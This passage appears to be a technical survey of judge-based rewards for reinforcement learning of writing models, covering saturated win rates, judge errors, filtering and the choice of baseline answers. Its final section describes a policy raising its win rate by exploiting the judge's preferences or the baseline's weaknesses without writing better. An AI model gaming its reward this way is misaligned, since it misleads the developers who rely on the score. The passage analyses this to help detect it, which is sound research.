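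Removing the judge's reasoning to recover the spread in its probabilities has had little effect on training. Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *RRC*, rewarded a policy with the judge's token probability. Removing the reasoning raised the policy's AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 31.4 to 32.4 percent with a 3-billion-parameter judge, but lowered it from 35.8 to 35.1 percent with an 8-billion-parameter one. Counting wins against several reference answers instead of using the probabilities gave higher win rates, 35.8 and 39.4 percent respectively, but took more judge calls.

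Agnihotri and Kapoor made the most promising attempt to make the probabilities trustworthy. They gave a 27-billion-parameter model a new output layer for answering multiple-choice questions about an answer, adjusted its probabilities using 1,024 labelled answers, and used them to reward a small model for solving mathematics problems. Over 25,600 answers that the small model wrote during training, the average calibration error was 0.074, compared with 0.141 for the same 27-billion-parameter model with its ordinary output and the same adjustment. But when they trained the small model only on problems it usually failed, the probabilities became overconfident, averaging 0.28 when 17 percent of answers were correct.

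Their judge assessed whether a mathematical answer was correct, which a checker can confirm. Labels for stories would have to be human preferences, and a developer would need very many of them to calibrate the top of the scale. If people preferred the new story in 990 of 1,000 comparisons, the 95 percent confidence interval for the true rate would run from about 98.2 to 99.5 percent. In log-odds, that interval runs from about 4.0 to 5.2, which is wider than most of the differences between the eight stories in the example.

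### When every answer wins

Hard verdicts lose information more abruptly. If each of G answers wins independently with probability p, then all of them win with probability p^G:

| Win rate on the prompt | All 8 win | All 16 win | All 64 win |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 17% | 3% | under 0.1% |
| 90% | 43% | 19% | 0.1% |
| 95% | 66% | 44% | 4% |
| 99% | 92% | 85% | 53% |

When all the rewards in a group are equal, the formula for the group-relative advantage divides zero by zero. *SCOPE-RL* (2026) describes the usual convention, which is to set every advantage to zero. In a batch of 512 prompts with eight answers each and a win rate of 99 percent, only about 40 prompts would provide any signal.

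The other 472 prompts may still affect the policy if the training objective includes a KL penalty. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) tested this with 190 mathematics problems that a model had either always solved or always failed in 512 attempts. Because the advantages were zero, the KL penalty dominated the updates. Such prompts therefore tend to keep the policy close to the starting model.

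The table probably understates the problem, because an average win rate hides differences between prompts. Suppose the policy always wins on nine prompts in ten and wins half the time on the tenth. Its average win rate is 95 percent, but with eight answers per prompt, about 90 percent of groups are all wins, compared with 66 percent if every prompt had a 95 percent win rate. *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* (2026) cites research showing that win-or-lose rewards are identical across a group more often than independent draws would predict.

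During training, the answers in a group can all score low or all score high. In *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026), a model with 0.6 billion parameters wrote eight answers to each mathematics problem. Over the first 200 steps, 61 percent of groups were all wrong and 5 percent were all correct. The pattern was the reverse in *Reward-Adaptive Co-Evolution of Policy and Rubric* (2026), where a judge set the reward by applying a list of criteria. Of the groups with no variation, 95.5 percent had every answer at 0.8 or higher, and 2.2 percent had every answer at 0.2 or lower. A policy can come to satisfy every item on a fixed list of criteria, much as it can come to beat a fixed baseline answer every time.

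More prompts also become saturated as a policy improves. *Save Your Saturated Data* (2026) found 443 newly saturated prompts by step 80 of a run in which accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 22 to 33 percent. The *Writing-Zero* team considered using a good answer from an earlier round as the comparison answer but decided against it because they expected the policy to produce better answers soon.

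### When most recorded losses are mistakes

As one-sided groups become more common, the policy learns from fewer and fewer losses. If seven library stories win and one loses, the mean reward is 0.875 and the standard deviation is about 0.33, so the losing story gets an advantage of −2.65 and each winner gets +0.38. The imbalance is worse in larger groups, where a single loss among 64 answers gets −7.94.

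That is a problem when the losing story is not actually worse than the baseline story. Suppose the judge gives the wrong verdict 5 percent of the time, whichever answer is better, and the policy deserves to win 99 percent of comparisons. Out of 10,000 comparisons, the judge wrongly records 495 of the 9,900 deserved wins as losses and correctly records 95 of the 100 deserved losses. Of the 590 recorded losses, 84 percent are mistakes.

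| True win rate | Recorded win rate | Share of recorded losses that are mistakes |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50.0% | 5% |
| 80% | 77.0% | 17% |
| 95% | 90.5% | 50% |
| 99% | 94.1% | 84% |

An error rate of 5 percent is realistic even when one answer is clearly better. Landesberg had GPT-5 compare pairs of answers that it had earlier given equal scores. It agreed with the reference labels on 94.1 percent of the pairs with the largest gaps in quality and 66.3 percent of those with the smallest.

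Random mistakes are arguably tolerable. *Rate or Fate?* (2026) shows mathematically that training with group-relative advantages moves in the right direction on average as long as good answers are more likely than bad ones to receive the reward. The example above easily meets this condition, since a story that deserves to win gets the reward 95 percent of the time and one that deserves to lose gets it 5 percent of the time. In an experiment in *The Illusion of Diversity* (2026), marking 5 percent of correct mathematical answers as wrong lowered a 1.5-billion-parameter model's average score only from 48.4 to 48.2, and marking 10 percent wrong lowered it to 47.8.

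The experiment is less reassuring for a saturated reward, because a small model fails so many mathematics problems that most of its recorded failures are real even with the added errors. At a true win rate of 99 percent, real losses are scarce, and the updates average out to the correct direction only after a great many of them, which mostly punish good stories at random. *Rate or Fate?* predicts that a policy learns fastest from prompts where good and bad answers are about equally common.

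The injected errors were also random, but a judge's errors may follow a pattern. Research cited in *Are Verifier Errors Independent Within a GRPO Group?* found that systematic errors can make training stall or collapse, and that the outcome depends more on the pattern of the errors than on their overall rate. For example, if the judge always marks down stories told out of order, those stories will make up a large share of the recorded losses, and the policy will learn to stop writing them.

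### How soon a policy reaches 99 percent

A win rate of 99 percent sounds like a large improvement, but a model can reach it without learning anything new. Draw 100 stories from the same model, set one aside at random as the opponent, and have the judge pick the best of the other 99. The opponent is the best of all 100 only one time in 100, so the chosen story wins 99 percent of the time. In general, the best of n samples beats another sample from the same model with probability

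$$\frac{n}{n+1}$$

Four samples give a win rate of 80 percent, and 19 give 95 percent. *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024) proves that these figures are upper limits. The true rate comes close to them when the model has many possible answers and no single one is likely, as with stories. A short factual question would produce many identical answers, which would tie. The calculation also assumes that the judge ranks answers consistently, and random errors would lower the recorded win rate.

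The same paper gives an upper limit of log n − (n − 1)/n on the KL divergence between the chosen answers' distribution and the original model's, which is about 3.6 for n = 99. Over a 400-token story, that is less than 0.01 per token. A policy that learned to write such stories directly would score 99 percent against its starting model's answers while remaining close to that model.

Those figures are averages over random opponents. With a single stored answer, the result depends on how good that answer is. A typical answer loses to half of the model's samples, so the best of seven samples beats it more than 99 percent of the time. If the stored answer is better than 90 percent of the model's samples, reaching a 99 percent win rate takes the best of 44.

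Picking the answer a judge scores highest may not improve the answers at all. Schweisthal, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Best-of-N Policy Evaluation for Inference-Time Alignment*, used a reward model to pick the highest-scoring of N answers to school mathematics problems from each of three models. As N grew, the chosen answers' scores kept rising, but their accuracy peaked and then fell.

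### What to log during training

The average reward alone doesn't reveal saturation, so a developer should also log the win rate for each prompt and the share of groups whose rewards are all identical. *SCOPE-RL* defines the complementary statistic, the share of prompts whose rewards vary. The developer should count all-win and all-loss groups separately, because they require opposite changes to the baseline answer. If the reward is a probability, the values in a group are almost never identical, so the developer should log the standard deviation within each group instead.

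Judge errors can hide saturation in both the win rate and the share of groups whose rewards vary. At a true win rate of 99 percent, 8 percent of groups of eight would vary with an error-free judge. With a 5 percent error rate, 39 percent would vary, mostly because of the judge's mistakes. The recorded win rate would also level off at 95 percent even for a policy that deserved to win every time, so a plateau below 100 percent doesn't prove that the policy can still improve.

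A developer can estimate the true win rate by comparing some of the judge's verdicts with human ones. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) measures how often a judge agrees with people when they prefer the model's answer (q₁) and when they prefer the opponent's (q₀). If w is the recorded win rate, the corrected one is

$$\frac{w + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

With both agreement rates at 0.95, a recorded win rate of 94.1 percent is corrected to 99 percent. Near 100 percent, the correction is sensitive to small errors in the agreement rates. If q₁ were 0.945 instead of 0.95, the corrected win rate would be about 99.6 percent, and the estimated rate of true losses would fall from 1 percent to about 0.4 percent.

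Win rates also need confidence intervals, but the most familiar kind, the Wald interval, fails near 100 percent. It extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the observed win rate. If a policy wins eight comparisons out of eight, the estimated standard error is zero, so the interval runs from 100 to 100 percent. The Wilson interval, which allows for losses that a small sample may have missed, runs from about 68 to 100 percent. Eight wins out of eight are therefore weak evidence that a prompt has saturated, and a developer should pool results from several recent steps before removing the prompt.

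Even 100 comparisons give only a rough estimate of the win rate. With 99 wins, the Wilson interval runs from 94.6 to 99.8 percent, so anywhere from 64 to 99 percent of groups of eight could be all wins. According to *Estimating Uncertainty in Classifier Performance with Applications to Large Language Models* (2026), the Wald interval is least reliable with small samples and high success rates. The Wilson, Agresti-Coull and Clopper-Pearson intervals are all reasonable choices, though the Wilson interval's coverage fell to 89 percent in one extreme case. *Position* (2025) likewise recommends against intervals based on the normal approximation for fewer than a few hundred data points.

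These formulas assume independent comparisons, but eight answers to the same prompt are not independent. For a win rate across many prompts, Landesberg's approach is safer. It repeatedly resamples whole prompts with all their answers and measures how much the win rate varies.

### Filtering one-sided groups, and what it costs

A common remedy is to discard groups whose rewards are all equal. DAPO, a variant of GRPO, generates answers to more prompts than it needs, drops these groups and continues until the batch is full. This keeps the number of useful prompts steady from step to step.

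*Writing-Zero*, which compares the policy's answers with one of its own samples, uses a stricter filter. Each answer earns +1 or −1, and the algorithm drops a prompt if the absolute value of the average exceeds 0.6. In a group of 16, it therefore keeps only prompts with 4 to 12 wins. The filter is meant to remove groups whose comparison answer is unusually good or bad, or has a superficial feature that affects the judge's verdict too much. With a fixed baseline answer, it would soon drop most prompts. At a win rate of 80 percent, about 40 percent of groups would pass, and at 95 percent, fewer than 1 percent would.

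Discarding one-sided groups wastes computation because, as *Difficulty-Estimated Policy Optimization* (2026) points out, the algorithm can't identify them until the policy has written all their answers. With eight answers per prompt and a filter that drops only groups with no variation, getting one useful group takes about three attempts at a win rate of 95 percent and 13 at 99 percent. At 99 percent, that means about 100 stories and 100 judge calls to get eight usable stories. The paper's method tries to avoid this waste by predicting each prompt's difficulty before the policy writes anything.

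*Writing-Zero* ran into this problem while training its judge. It dropped examples that the judge got right every time or wrong every time, and eventually it was dropping more than 95 percent of them, so each useful example took at least 20 attempts. Training became so slow that *Writing-Zero* stopped it before the judge's accuracy had clearly levelled off.

Filtering may not improve the final model either. *ReNCE* (2026), which trains models to reason, got better results from keeping only prompts on which at least half the answers failed than from removing only the one-sided groups, as DAPO does. But *Cost-Aware Learning* (2026) found that plain GRPO beat GRPO with filtering on a 1.5-billion-parameter model, and dropped the filter from its larger experiments. Both papers used tasks with checkable answers, where an answer marked wrong usually is wrong.

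If the judge makes mistakes, filtering may concentrate them. At a true win rate of 99 percent and a judge error rate of 5 percent, the filter would keep 39 percent of groups of eight, and in about four in five of those, every recorded loss would be a judge error.

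## Choosing how strong the baseline answer should be, and how many to use

A developer can make one-sided groups rarer, instead of filtering them out, by storing a better baseline answer. The policy will need longer to beat a good library story every time than a mediocre one. But if the baseline story is too good, it beats all eight of the policy's stories from the first step, which is no more informative than losing to all of them.

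### How much room a baseline answer leaves

The Bradley-Terry model puts numbers on this trade-off. Let ℓ be the baseline answer's lead at the start of training, meaning its quality score minus the typical score of the policy's answers. Once the policy has improved by d points, it wins with probability

$$p = \sigma(d - \ell)$$

With hard verdicts and eight independent answers, the share of groups that contain both wins and losses is 1 − p⁸ − (1 − p)⁸, where p is the probability that an answer beats the baseline. This share stays above one half while p is between about 8 and 92 percent, a range 4.8 units wide in log-odds. A stronger baseline makes the model reach this range later in training but doesn't widen it.

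| Baseline answer's lead | Win rate at the start | Groups with wins and losses at the start | Improvement before fewer than half the groups are mixed |
|---|---|---|---|
| −2 points | 88% | 64% | 0.4 points |
| 0 | 50% | 99% | 2.4 points |
| 1 point | 27% | 92% | 3.4 points |
| 2.4 points | 8% | 50% | 4.8 points |
| 4 points | 2% | 14% | 6.4 points, if the policy gets that far |

A baseline answer about one point better than the policy's own seems like a good tradeoff. Compared with an equally good baseline, it loses another 7 percentage points of the early groups but gives the policy about 40 percent more room to improve. In practice the useful range is probably narrower, because the answers in a real group tend to win or lose together.

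A weak baseline answer stops being useful only after the policy has learned from it, and the developer can keep the model as it was at that point. A baseline answer that is too strong fails at the start, before the policy has learned anything.

Rare wins also change the updates themselves. *HPO* (2026), a paper on training with scarce rewards, derives the probability that an answer gets a positive or a negative advantage when each of N answers wins independently with probability p:

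$$p_{+} = p\,(1 - p^{N-1}), \qquad p_{-} = (1-p)\,\big(1 - (1-p)^{N-1}\big)$$

With eight answers per group and a 5 percent win rate, 5 percent of answers get a positive advantage and 29 percent a negative one. The rest are in groups with no wins and get an advantage of zero. Most of the nonzero updates therefore lower the probability of an answer the policy wrote, which gives little information about what to write instead.

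Judge errors make this worse. If the policy deserves to win 1 percent of comparisons and the judge errs 5 percent of the time, 84 percent of the recorded wins are mistakes. A lone win among eight stories gets an advantage of +2.65, so a mistaken win teaches the policy to imitate a bad story, whereas a mistaken loss under saturation teaches it to avoid a good one. If the bad story won because some feature fooled the judge, the policy will write more stories with that feature, and they will win too.

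### Training against references of different quality

Lei and colleagues tested the effect of baseline quality by training their 7-billion-parameter writing model several times, each time with a different fixed set of baseline answers. One set came from the starting model, one from Qwen-Plus and one from DeepSeek-R1. The last set contained the best available answer to each prompt, as graded by a model built to evaluate long-form writing.

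| Source of the baseline answers | WritingBench score | Change from before training |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 83.71 | – |
| Starting model | 86.80 | +3.09 |
| Qwen-Plus | 86.98 | +3.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 86.15 | +2.44 |
| Best available answer | 82.51 | −1.20 |

Using the best available answers as the baseline left the model worse than before training. Lei and colleagues attribute this to scarce positive rewards early on, which destabilised learning. The drop of 1.20 points is about five times the spread of 0.23 between repeated evaluations of the model trained against Qwen-Plus, but because the run was unstable, it might have ended differently with another random seed.

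There is much less evidence that a weak baseline does harm. Lei and colleagues write that using the starting model's answers as the baseline made the reward saturate quickly and halted progress. Yet the model trained against them finished only 0.18 points behind the one trained against Qwen-Plus, a gap within the spread. If the reward did saturate, it did so after the policy had made nearly all the gains that the other baseline answers produced.

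The comparison may not include a truly weak baseline. Lei and colleagues had already fine-tuned the starting model for writing, and it scored 83.71 on WritingBench, while Qwen-Plus scored 77.62. Qwen-Plus led on the average of three writing benchmarks, but only by 83.27 to 82.17. The two models used to write baseline answers were therefore probably close in strength, which would explain why they gave such similar results. The baseline answer came first in each comparison, so if the judge favoured the first answer, as Lei and colleagues expected, every baseline was also somewhat harder to beat than its text alone would make it.

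Lei and colleagues' choice of prompts probably made the strongest baseline answers look more harmful than they usually would be. Before training, they graded all the stored answers and kept the 1,500 prompts on which the best stored answer scored furthest above the policy's. The average gap was 9.16 points on those prompts, against 3.64 on the full set. The test of baseline quality evidently used the selected prompts, because its Qwen-Plus result of 86.98 is the same figure they report for training on them.

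The same selection helped when the baseline answers came from Qwen-Plus. Training on the full set of prompts gave 85.91, about a point less than training on the selected ones. Prompts for which much better answers exist seem to be good to learn from, provided the policy doesn't have to beat the best of those answers to earn a reward.

### Training against weaker and stronger models

Zhao and colleagues varied the strength of the opponent over a wider range. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on UltraFeedback, a general set of prompts, with 128 prompts per step, against one opponent's stored answers at a time. Before training, the policy's AlpacaEval win rate was 33.35 percent, or 33.59 percent with length control. The table gives the raw rate, then the length-controlled one.

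| Opponent | Step 100 | Step 300 | Step 500 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 38.45 / 37.18 | 39.75 / 37.52 | 37.64 / 35.72 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 46.40 / 35.11 | 45.84 / 34.98 | 48.20 / 35.84 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 45.90 / 36.18 | 47.20 / 34.46 | 51.18 / 35.55 |
| Qwen3-8B | 44.04 / 35.90 | 44.22 / 32.63 | 46.46 / 34.26 |

In another run, the opponent was Qwen2.5-7B, the policy's own starting model. The raw win rate rose from 44.47 percent at step 100 to 49.19 percent at step 500, slightly above the result against the 14-billion-parameter model.

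Training against the weakest opponent gave the lowest raw win rate at every checkpoint, by more than four points. With length control, it gave the highest win rate at steps 100 and 300 and practically the same rate as the 14- and 32-billion-parameter opponents at step 500. The evidence for using a strong opponent in these experiments therefore comes almost entirely from the raw rates, and answer length seems to account for much of the difference. At step 500, the raw rate was about 2 points higher than the length-controlled rate in the run against the 1.5-billion-parameter model and nearly 16 points higher in the run against the 32-billion-parameter model.

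This doesn't show that a weak opponent trains the policy better. Zhao and colleagues' length guard allows the policy 300 words more than the opponent wrote, so a brief opponent also keeps the policy's answers shorter. If the 1.5-billion-parameter model wrote shorter answers than the other opponents, the good length-controlled results from training against it may be due to the length of its answers and have little to do with their quality. A developer could test this by giving every run the same word limit.

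Chance could also explain part of the ranking. AlpacaEval has 805 prompts, so an ordinary win rate near 36 percent has a standard error of about 1.7 points. Comparing two policies on the same prompts is usually more precise, but the one-point lead over the 32-billion-parameter opponent at step 100 is still small. On MT-Bench, which scores multi-turn conversation out of 10, the two best results at step 300 came from training against Qwen3-8B (8.15) and the 1.5-billion-parameter model (8.13), up from 7.84 before training.

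The one sign of saturation comes from the run against the 1.5-billion-parameter model, the only one of the five whose raw win rate was lower at step 500 than at step 100. Its MT-Bench score also fell, from 8.13 at step 300 to 7.76 at step 500, below its starting score. A reward with no real losses left to penalize could produce this pattern, but the run against Qwen3-8B lost almost as much on MT-Bench over the same steps.

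The results for strong opponents are harder to reconcile with those of Lei and colleagues. Before training, Zhao and colleagues estimated each model's strength on the Elo scale, a rating system from chess. They rated the policy at 1350, the 14-billion-parameter model at 1400, the 32-billion-parameter model at 1700 and Qwen3-8B at 2000. By these ratings, the policy would initially win 43, 12 and 2 percent of comparisons against the three opponents, respectively. At 2 percent, about five in six groups of eight would contain no wins, yet the policy trained against Qwen3-8B improved almost as fast as the others in the first 100 steps.

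The ratings were rough guesses and may have overstated Qwen3-8B's lead. Errors by the judge, Qwen3-14B, may also have obscured how few wins were deserved. It did little better than chance in Zhao and colleagues' test on creative writing, and a judge that often errs gives the weaker side many wins. Such a judge makes a strong baseline answer look beatable, but the policy learns less from beating it.

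### Evidence from benchmarks

Benchmark designers face a similar choice when they compare many models with one stored set of answers. In *Mediocrity is the key for LLM as a Judge Anchor Selection*, Don-Yehiya, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) tried each of 22 models as the baseline on the 750 prompts of Arena-Hard-v2.0. They checked how well each resulting ranking matched one based on every pair of models. Across five judges, this took about 866,000 comparisons.

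Models in the middle of the ranking made the best baselines. With DeepSeek-V3 as the judge, the rank correlation was 0.957 when the baseline was Gemma 3 27B, a mid-level model. It was 0.827 with Llama 4 Maverick, near the bottom, and 0.818 with o3, the strongest model of the 22. o3 beat every other model on about 500 of the 750 prompts, so those comparisons didn't help rank the other models.

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that two models got different verdicts against the same baseline on 45 percent of prompts when the baseline was o3, and on 61 percent when it was o3 Mini, the most informative baseline. To detect that one model wins 55 percent of the prompts on which the verdicts differ, an evaluator would need about 1,370 prompts with o3 and 1,010 with o3 Mini.

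A baseline answer can likewise separate eight answers from one policy only if some of them win and some lose. But the benchmark result doesn't carry over unchanged, because a policy improves during training, while the 22 models stayed the same throughout the evaluation. A baseline answer that starts in the middle of the policy's range will end up at the bottom, which favours starting with one somewhat above the middle.

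It is also a reason to choose the baseline answer separately for each prompt. Even o3 failed to beat at least one rival on about 250 prompts, so a model that is too strong a baseline on average can still supply suitable answers to many prompts.

### Four baseline answers instead of one

A developer who stores several baseline answers of different quality doesn't have to get the strength of any one exactly right. Each new answer's reward is the share of these baselines it beats.

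Suppose four baseline library stories have quality scores of 0, 2, 4 and 6. The policy's eight stories are the ones from the earlier example. Their probabilities of beating a baseline story that scores 0 run from 0.95 down to 0.20, so their quality scores run from about 2.9 down to −1.4. To keep the arithmetic simple, assume the judge always prefers the story with the higher score.

The best story beats two of the four baseline stories, the next four beat one, and the last three beat none. Their rewards are 0.5, 0.25 and 0, and their group-relative advantages are +1.89, +0.38 and −1.13. If every story improves by four points, the best one beats all four baseline stories, the next four beat three, and the last three beat two. Every reward rises by 0.5, so the advantages stay the same. Against the single baseline story with a score of 0, all eight improved stories would win and every advantage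 would be zero.

Using several baseline answers instead of one also separates more of the policy's answers from one another. The policy's eight stories form 28 pairs. One baseline story with hard verdicts can separate at most 16 of these pairs, when four stories win and four lose. The four baseline stories in this example separate 19 pairs, and could separate up to 25 if the policy's stories were spread more evenly between them.

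Real verdicts are partly random, so a fairer comparison is how clearly a small improvement shows up in the reward. The last two columns below divide the reward gained per point of quality by the random scatter in the reward. The judge votes four times independently on the single baseline story and once on each of the four graded stories, so both options use the same number of votes.

| Quality score of the new story | Win rate against one baseline | Share of four baselines beaten | Clarity with one baseline | Clarity with four baselines |
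|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 16% | 1.00 | 0.61 |
| 2 | 88% | 38% | 0.65 | 0.69 |
| 4 | 98% | 62% | 0.27 | 0.69 |
| 6 | 99.8% | 84% | 0.10 | 0.61 |
| 8 | 99.97% | 97% | 0.04 | 0.35 |

At the start, the single baseline story gives the clearer signal, because all four votes go to a close comparison. That advantage is gone once the policy has improved by two points, and at six points the graded set's signal is about six times as clear. The drawback of the graded set's wider range is that some of the judge's calls always go to comparisons whose outcome is almost certain.

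A developer can measure the spacing between neighbouring baseline answers from how often one beats the other, even though nobody can read the quality scores themselves off a text. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a gap of two points means the better answer wins about 88 percent of the time.

### Experiments with several fixed answers

In *RRC*, Wang and colleagues call this kind of reward anchor-guided ranking. For n stored answers a₁ to aₙ, the reward for the policy's answer yᵢ is

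$$r(y_i) = \alpha \sum_{k=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\,y_i \succ a_k\,]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a win and 0 for a loss, and the scaling factor α was 0.1. In the main experiments, the policy wrote eight answers to each prompt, and the judge compared each answer with eight stored answers in random order. Making eight comparisons per answer partly averages out the judge's position bias. One wrong verdict also changes the share of wins by only an eighth, whereas with a single baseline answer it reverses the reward.

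On AlpacaEval 2, the method gave a Llama policy with 8 billion parameters win rates of 35.8 percent with the smaller judge and 39.4 percent with the larger one. Both were roughly four points higher than with a reward based on the judge's probability. A Qwen policy with 7 billion parameters gained about as much, from 30.9 to 34.5 percent. The Llama policy gained more on WildBench, a test built from real user requests and scored from 0 to 100, where its scores rose from 50.2 to 56.8 and from 48.3 to 58.1.

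This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the number of baseline answers, because the two methods also differed in the source of those answers and the form of the reward. The probability-based reward compared each answer with a single one that the current policy had just written, while the other method counted wins against eight stored answers from a fixed reference model.

Wang and colleagues ruled out the simplest alternative explanation, that the new method just used more judge calls. In a test with the smaller judge, they gave the probability-based method the same number of calls. A majority vote over the repeated judgments reached 32.8 percent and an average of the probabilities reached 30.1 percent, both well below the new method's 35.8 percent. The source of the opposing answers may not matter much either, since counting each answer's wins against the policy's other samples gave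 similar results, 36.4 and 38.7 percent with the two judges. The likelier causes are therefore the number of different opposing answers and the counting of wins. A run with one stored answer from the reference model would help to separate them.

Adding stored answers improved the results, but with diminishing returns. Eight or 16 gave most of the gain, and at 256 the results levelled off or fell slightly. Wang and colleagues suggest that so many answers from one model become repetitive. Repetition would explain the levelling off, but it explains the fall less well, because redundant comparisons waste calls without making the estimate worse. The fall may therefore be variation between runs.

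The stored answers in *RRC* were independent samples from one model, not chosen to differ in strength, so their quality varied only as much as that model's output does. If the model's answers have a standard deviation of one point, eight of them typically span less than three points, whereas those in the worked example span six. Counting wins against them therefore mainly gives a more precise estimate of the win rate against that one model, and the count will saturate once the policy regularly writes better answers than the model's best.

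*Tournament Style RL*, presented at ICML 2026, comes closer to the worked example. Before training, it collects and ranks a small, fixed set of reference answers chosen to span a range of quality. During training, the judge compares each of the policy's answers with every reference, and the reward is the share of wins. The paper reports clearly better results than existing methods on four subjective tasks with two models, and people who compared the outputs blind agreed. These results support the method as a whole, but showing that the range of quality itself helps would require a comparison with an equally large set of references that are all similar in quality.

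### What several baseline answers cost

If the policy writes m answers and the developer stores n baseline answers, each prompt takes m × n judge calls. Comparing every pair among the policy's own answers takes m(m − 1)/2. With eight answers and eight baselines, the first method takes 64 calls and the second takes 28.

| Answers per prompt | One baseline | Four baselines | Eight baselines | All pairs among the answers |
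|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 8 | 32 | 64 | 28 |
| 16 | 16 | 64 | 128 | 120 |
| 64 | 64 | 256 | 512 | 2,016 |

Wang and colleagues say that using stored answers takes less computation. By their formula, this is true only when the number of stored answers, n, is less than (m − 1)/2, where m is the number of answers sampled per prompt, so the savings come with large groups of sampled answers. With eight sampled answers, a developer could store at most three and still save computation. Their main experiments used eight of each.

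How much the extra calls matter depends on who runs the judge. Wang and colleagues ran eight copies of the judge on eight GPUs while the policy trained. With the larger judge, training took 10.6 hours with eight stored answers and 10.5 hours with the single-answer method. Taking eight votes on every comparison, or 512 calls per prompt, lengthened training to only 11.8 hours and raised the AlpacaEval 2 win rate from 39.4 to 41.3 percent. Generating the stored answers beforehand took about an hour on 16 GPUs.

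Using more baseline answers raises the bill for a developer who pays per call. Lei and colleagues spent roughly $54 per training run on a single comparison per answer, so four baseline answers would cost about $216 and eight about $432. Preparing their data, including writing and grading the stored answers, cost about $609 in fees and took 76 GPU hours, but they had to do that only once. It also gave them up to five ranked answers to each prompt, so a team that has prepared its data this way already has graded baselines to choose from.

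Ranking the baseline answers in advance can also reduce the number of judge calls. The judge can compare a new story with a middle baseline first, then with a better or worse one depending on the verdict. This places the story among four baselines in at most three calls and among eight in at most four. However, it makes the reward less robust, because a wrong first verdict puts the story in the wrong half of the ranking and no later comparison corrects it.

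### Checking the choice before training

A short trial with the untrained policy shows whether the baseline answers are suitable. The developer samples a group of answers to each prompt, has the judge compare them with each candidate baseline, and measures the share of groups in which every answer gets the same reward. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (2026) calls this share the group-level reward uniformity rate and uses it to assess judges for open-ended training. The baselines are too strong if the rate is high because every answer in many groups loses, and too weak if it is high because every answer in many groups wins.

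In the trial, the developer needs more than one group of eight per prompt before rejecting a baseline answer. If the policy loses all eight comparisons, the Wilson interval for its win rate still runs from 0 to 32 percent, which includes the 27 percent expected when the baseline answer leads by one point. After 32 straight losses, the upper limit is about 11 percent, and the developer can replace that baseline answer with a weaker one or use both.

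## Learning to beat one baseline without getting better, and how to catch it

A well-chosen baseline answer keeps the reward informative for longer, but three failures can still raise the win rate without making the policy write better.

A policy can raise its win rate without writing better by overfitting to the baseline, the judge or the training prompts. In baseline overfitting, it learns features that help only against that baseline, such as long farewells that win only against stories that end abruptly. In judge overfitting, it exploits the judge's preferences. If the judge scores ornate similes highly, adding them helps against any opponent. The policy can also memorise the training prompts, so that it learns what works for a prompt about an overdue library book but writes no better on new prompts.

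### When a policy can exploit a baseline answer

Under the Bradley-Terry model, a long farewell that helps a story against one baseline can't hurt it against another, so the best policy is the same for both baselines. Baseline overfitting can change which policy is best only if how the judge values an answer depends on what it is compared with.

This can easily happen when a judge weighs several qualities at once. Suppose it ranks three library stories on plot, voice and ending, and prefers whichever of two stories is better on at least two of these:

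| Story | Plot | Voice | Ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Best | Middle | Worst |
| B | Worst | Best | Middle |
| C | Middle | Worst | Best |

Story B beats story A, C beats B, and A beats C. The reward therefore teaches the policy to write A when the baseline is C, and B when the baseline is A.

Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Back to Blackwell*, trace such cycles to merging several criteria into one verdict and to judging a single criterion inconsistently. Asking the judge about each criterion separately reduced the cycles in their tests but did not eliminate them.

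*Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge* (Xu, Ruis and colleagues, 2025) measured how often judges contradict themselves in this way, using AlpacaEval prompts and answers from three models at a time. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 4 percent of prompts when the models clearly differed in strength and on 8.5 percent when all three were about equally good. GPT-3.5-Turbo's preferences were inconsistent on 21 to 23 percent of prompts in every case. Letting the judge reason first, or declare ties, increased the inconsistency.

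The contradictions mostly cancelled out when averaged over all prompts and both orders of presentation, and the study found no cycles among 20 models. The choice of baseline still affected the rankings. On average, only 61 percent of models held the same position in two rankings made with different baselines, though some closely matched models may have swapped places by chance.

These rates may understate the problem in training. None of the study's 20 models had been optimised against its baselines, whereas reinforcement learning rewards any answer that wins, including one that wins only because of a rare inconsistency.

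### Two policies and two baselines

Suppose a developer can choose between two policies, a specialist and an all-rounder:

| Policy | Win rate against the training baseline | Win rate against a held-out baseline | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specialist | 90% | 40% | 65% |
| All-rounder | 70% | 70% | 70% |

The reward depends only on the training baseline, so the specialist scores 0.90 and the all-rounder 0.70. If half the stories in a group were of each kind, the specialist's stories would get an average advantage of about +0.25 and the all-rounder's about −0.25. GRPO would therefore make the specialist's kind of writing more probable. Rewarding wins against both baselines equally would put the all-rounder narrowly ahead, but the specialist would lead again if more than 60 percent of the comparisons were against the training baseline.

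The 40 percent is hard to interpret without the starting model's win rate against the held-out baseline. The specialist has improved against that baseline if the starting model's rate was 20 percent, but has got worse if it was 50 percent.

Even the full table doesn't prove that the judge is inconsistent. The all-rounder might write a brilliant story 70 percent of the time and a terrible one otherwise, which would give it a 70 percent win rate against almost any baseline. The specialist might always write a decent story that is better than the training baseline but slightly worse than the held-out one. Both policies would then fit the Bradley-Terry model, and the reward would just be higher for steady competence. To rule this out, the developer can have the judge compare individual stories with both baselines several times. Under the Bradley-Terry model, a story that wins more often than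 another against one baseline can't win less often against the other, except by chance.

The model also predicts that if the policy's answers are consistent in quality, a real improvement adds the same amount to the log-odds of winning against every baseline. A policy that goes from winning 50 to 90 percent of the time against the training baseline gains about 2.2 in log-odds. If it used to beat a held-out baseline 30 percent of the time, it should now beat it about 79 percent of the time. If it wins only 45 percent of the time, most of the gain was probably specific to the training baseline.

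### The nearest tests come from games

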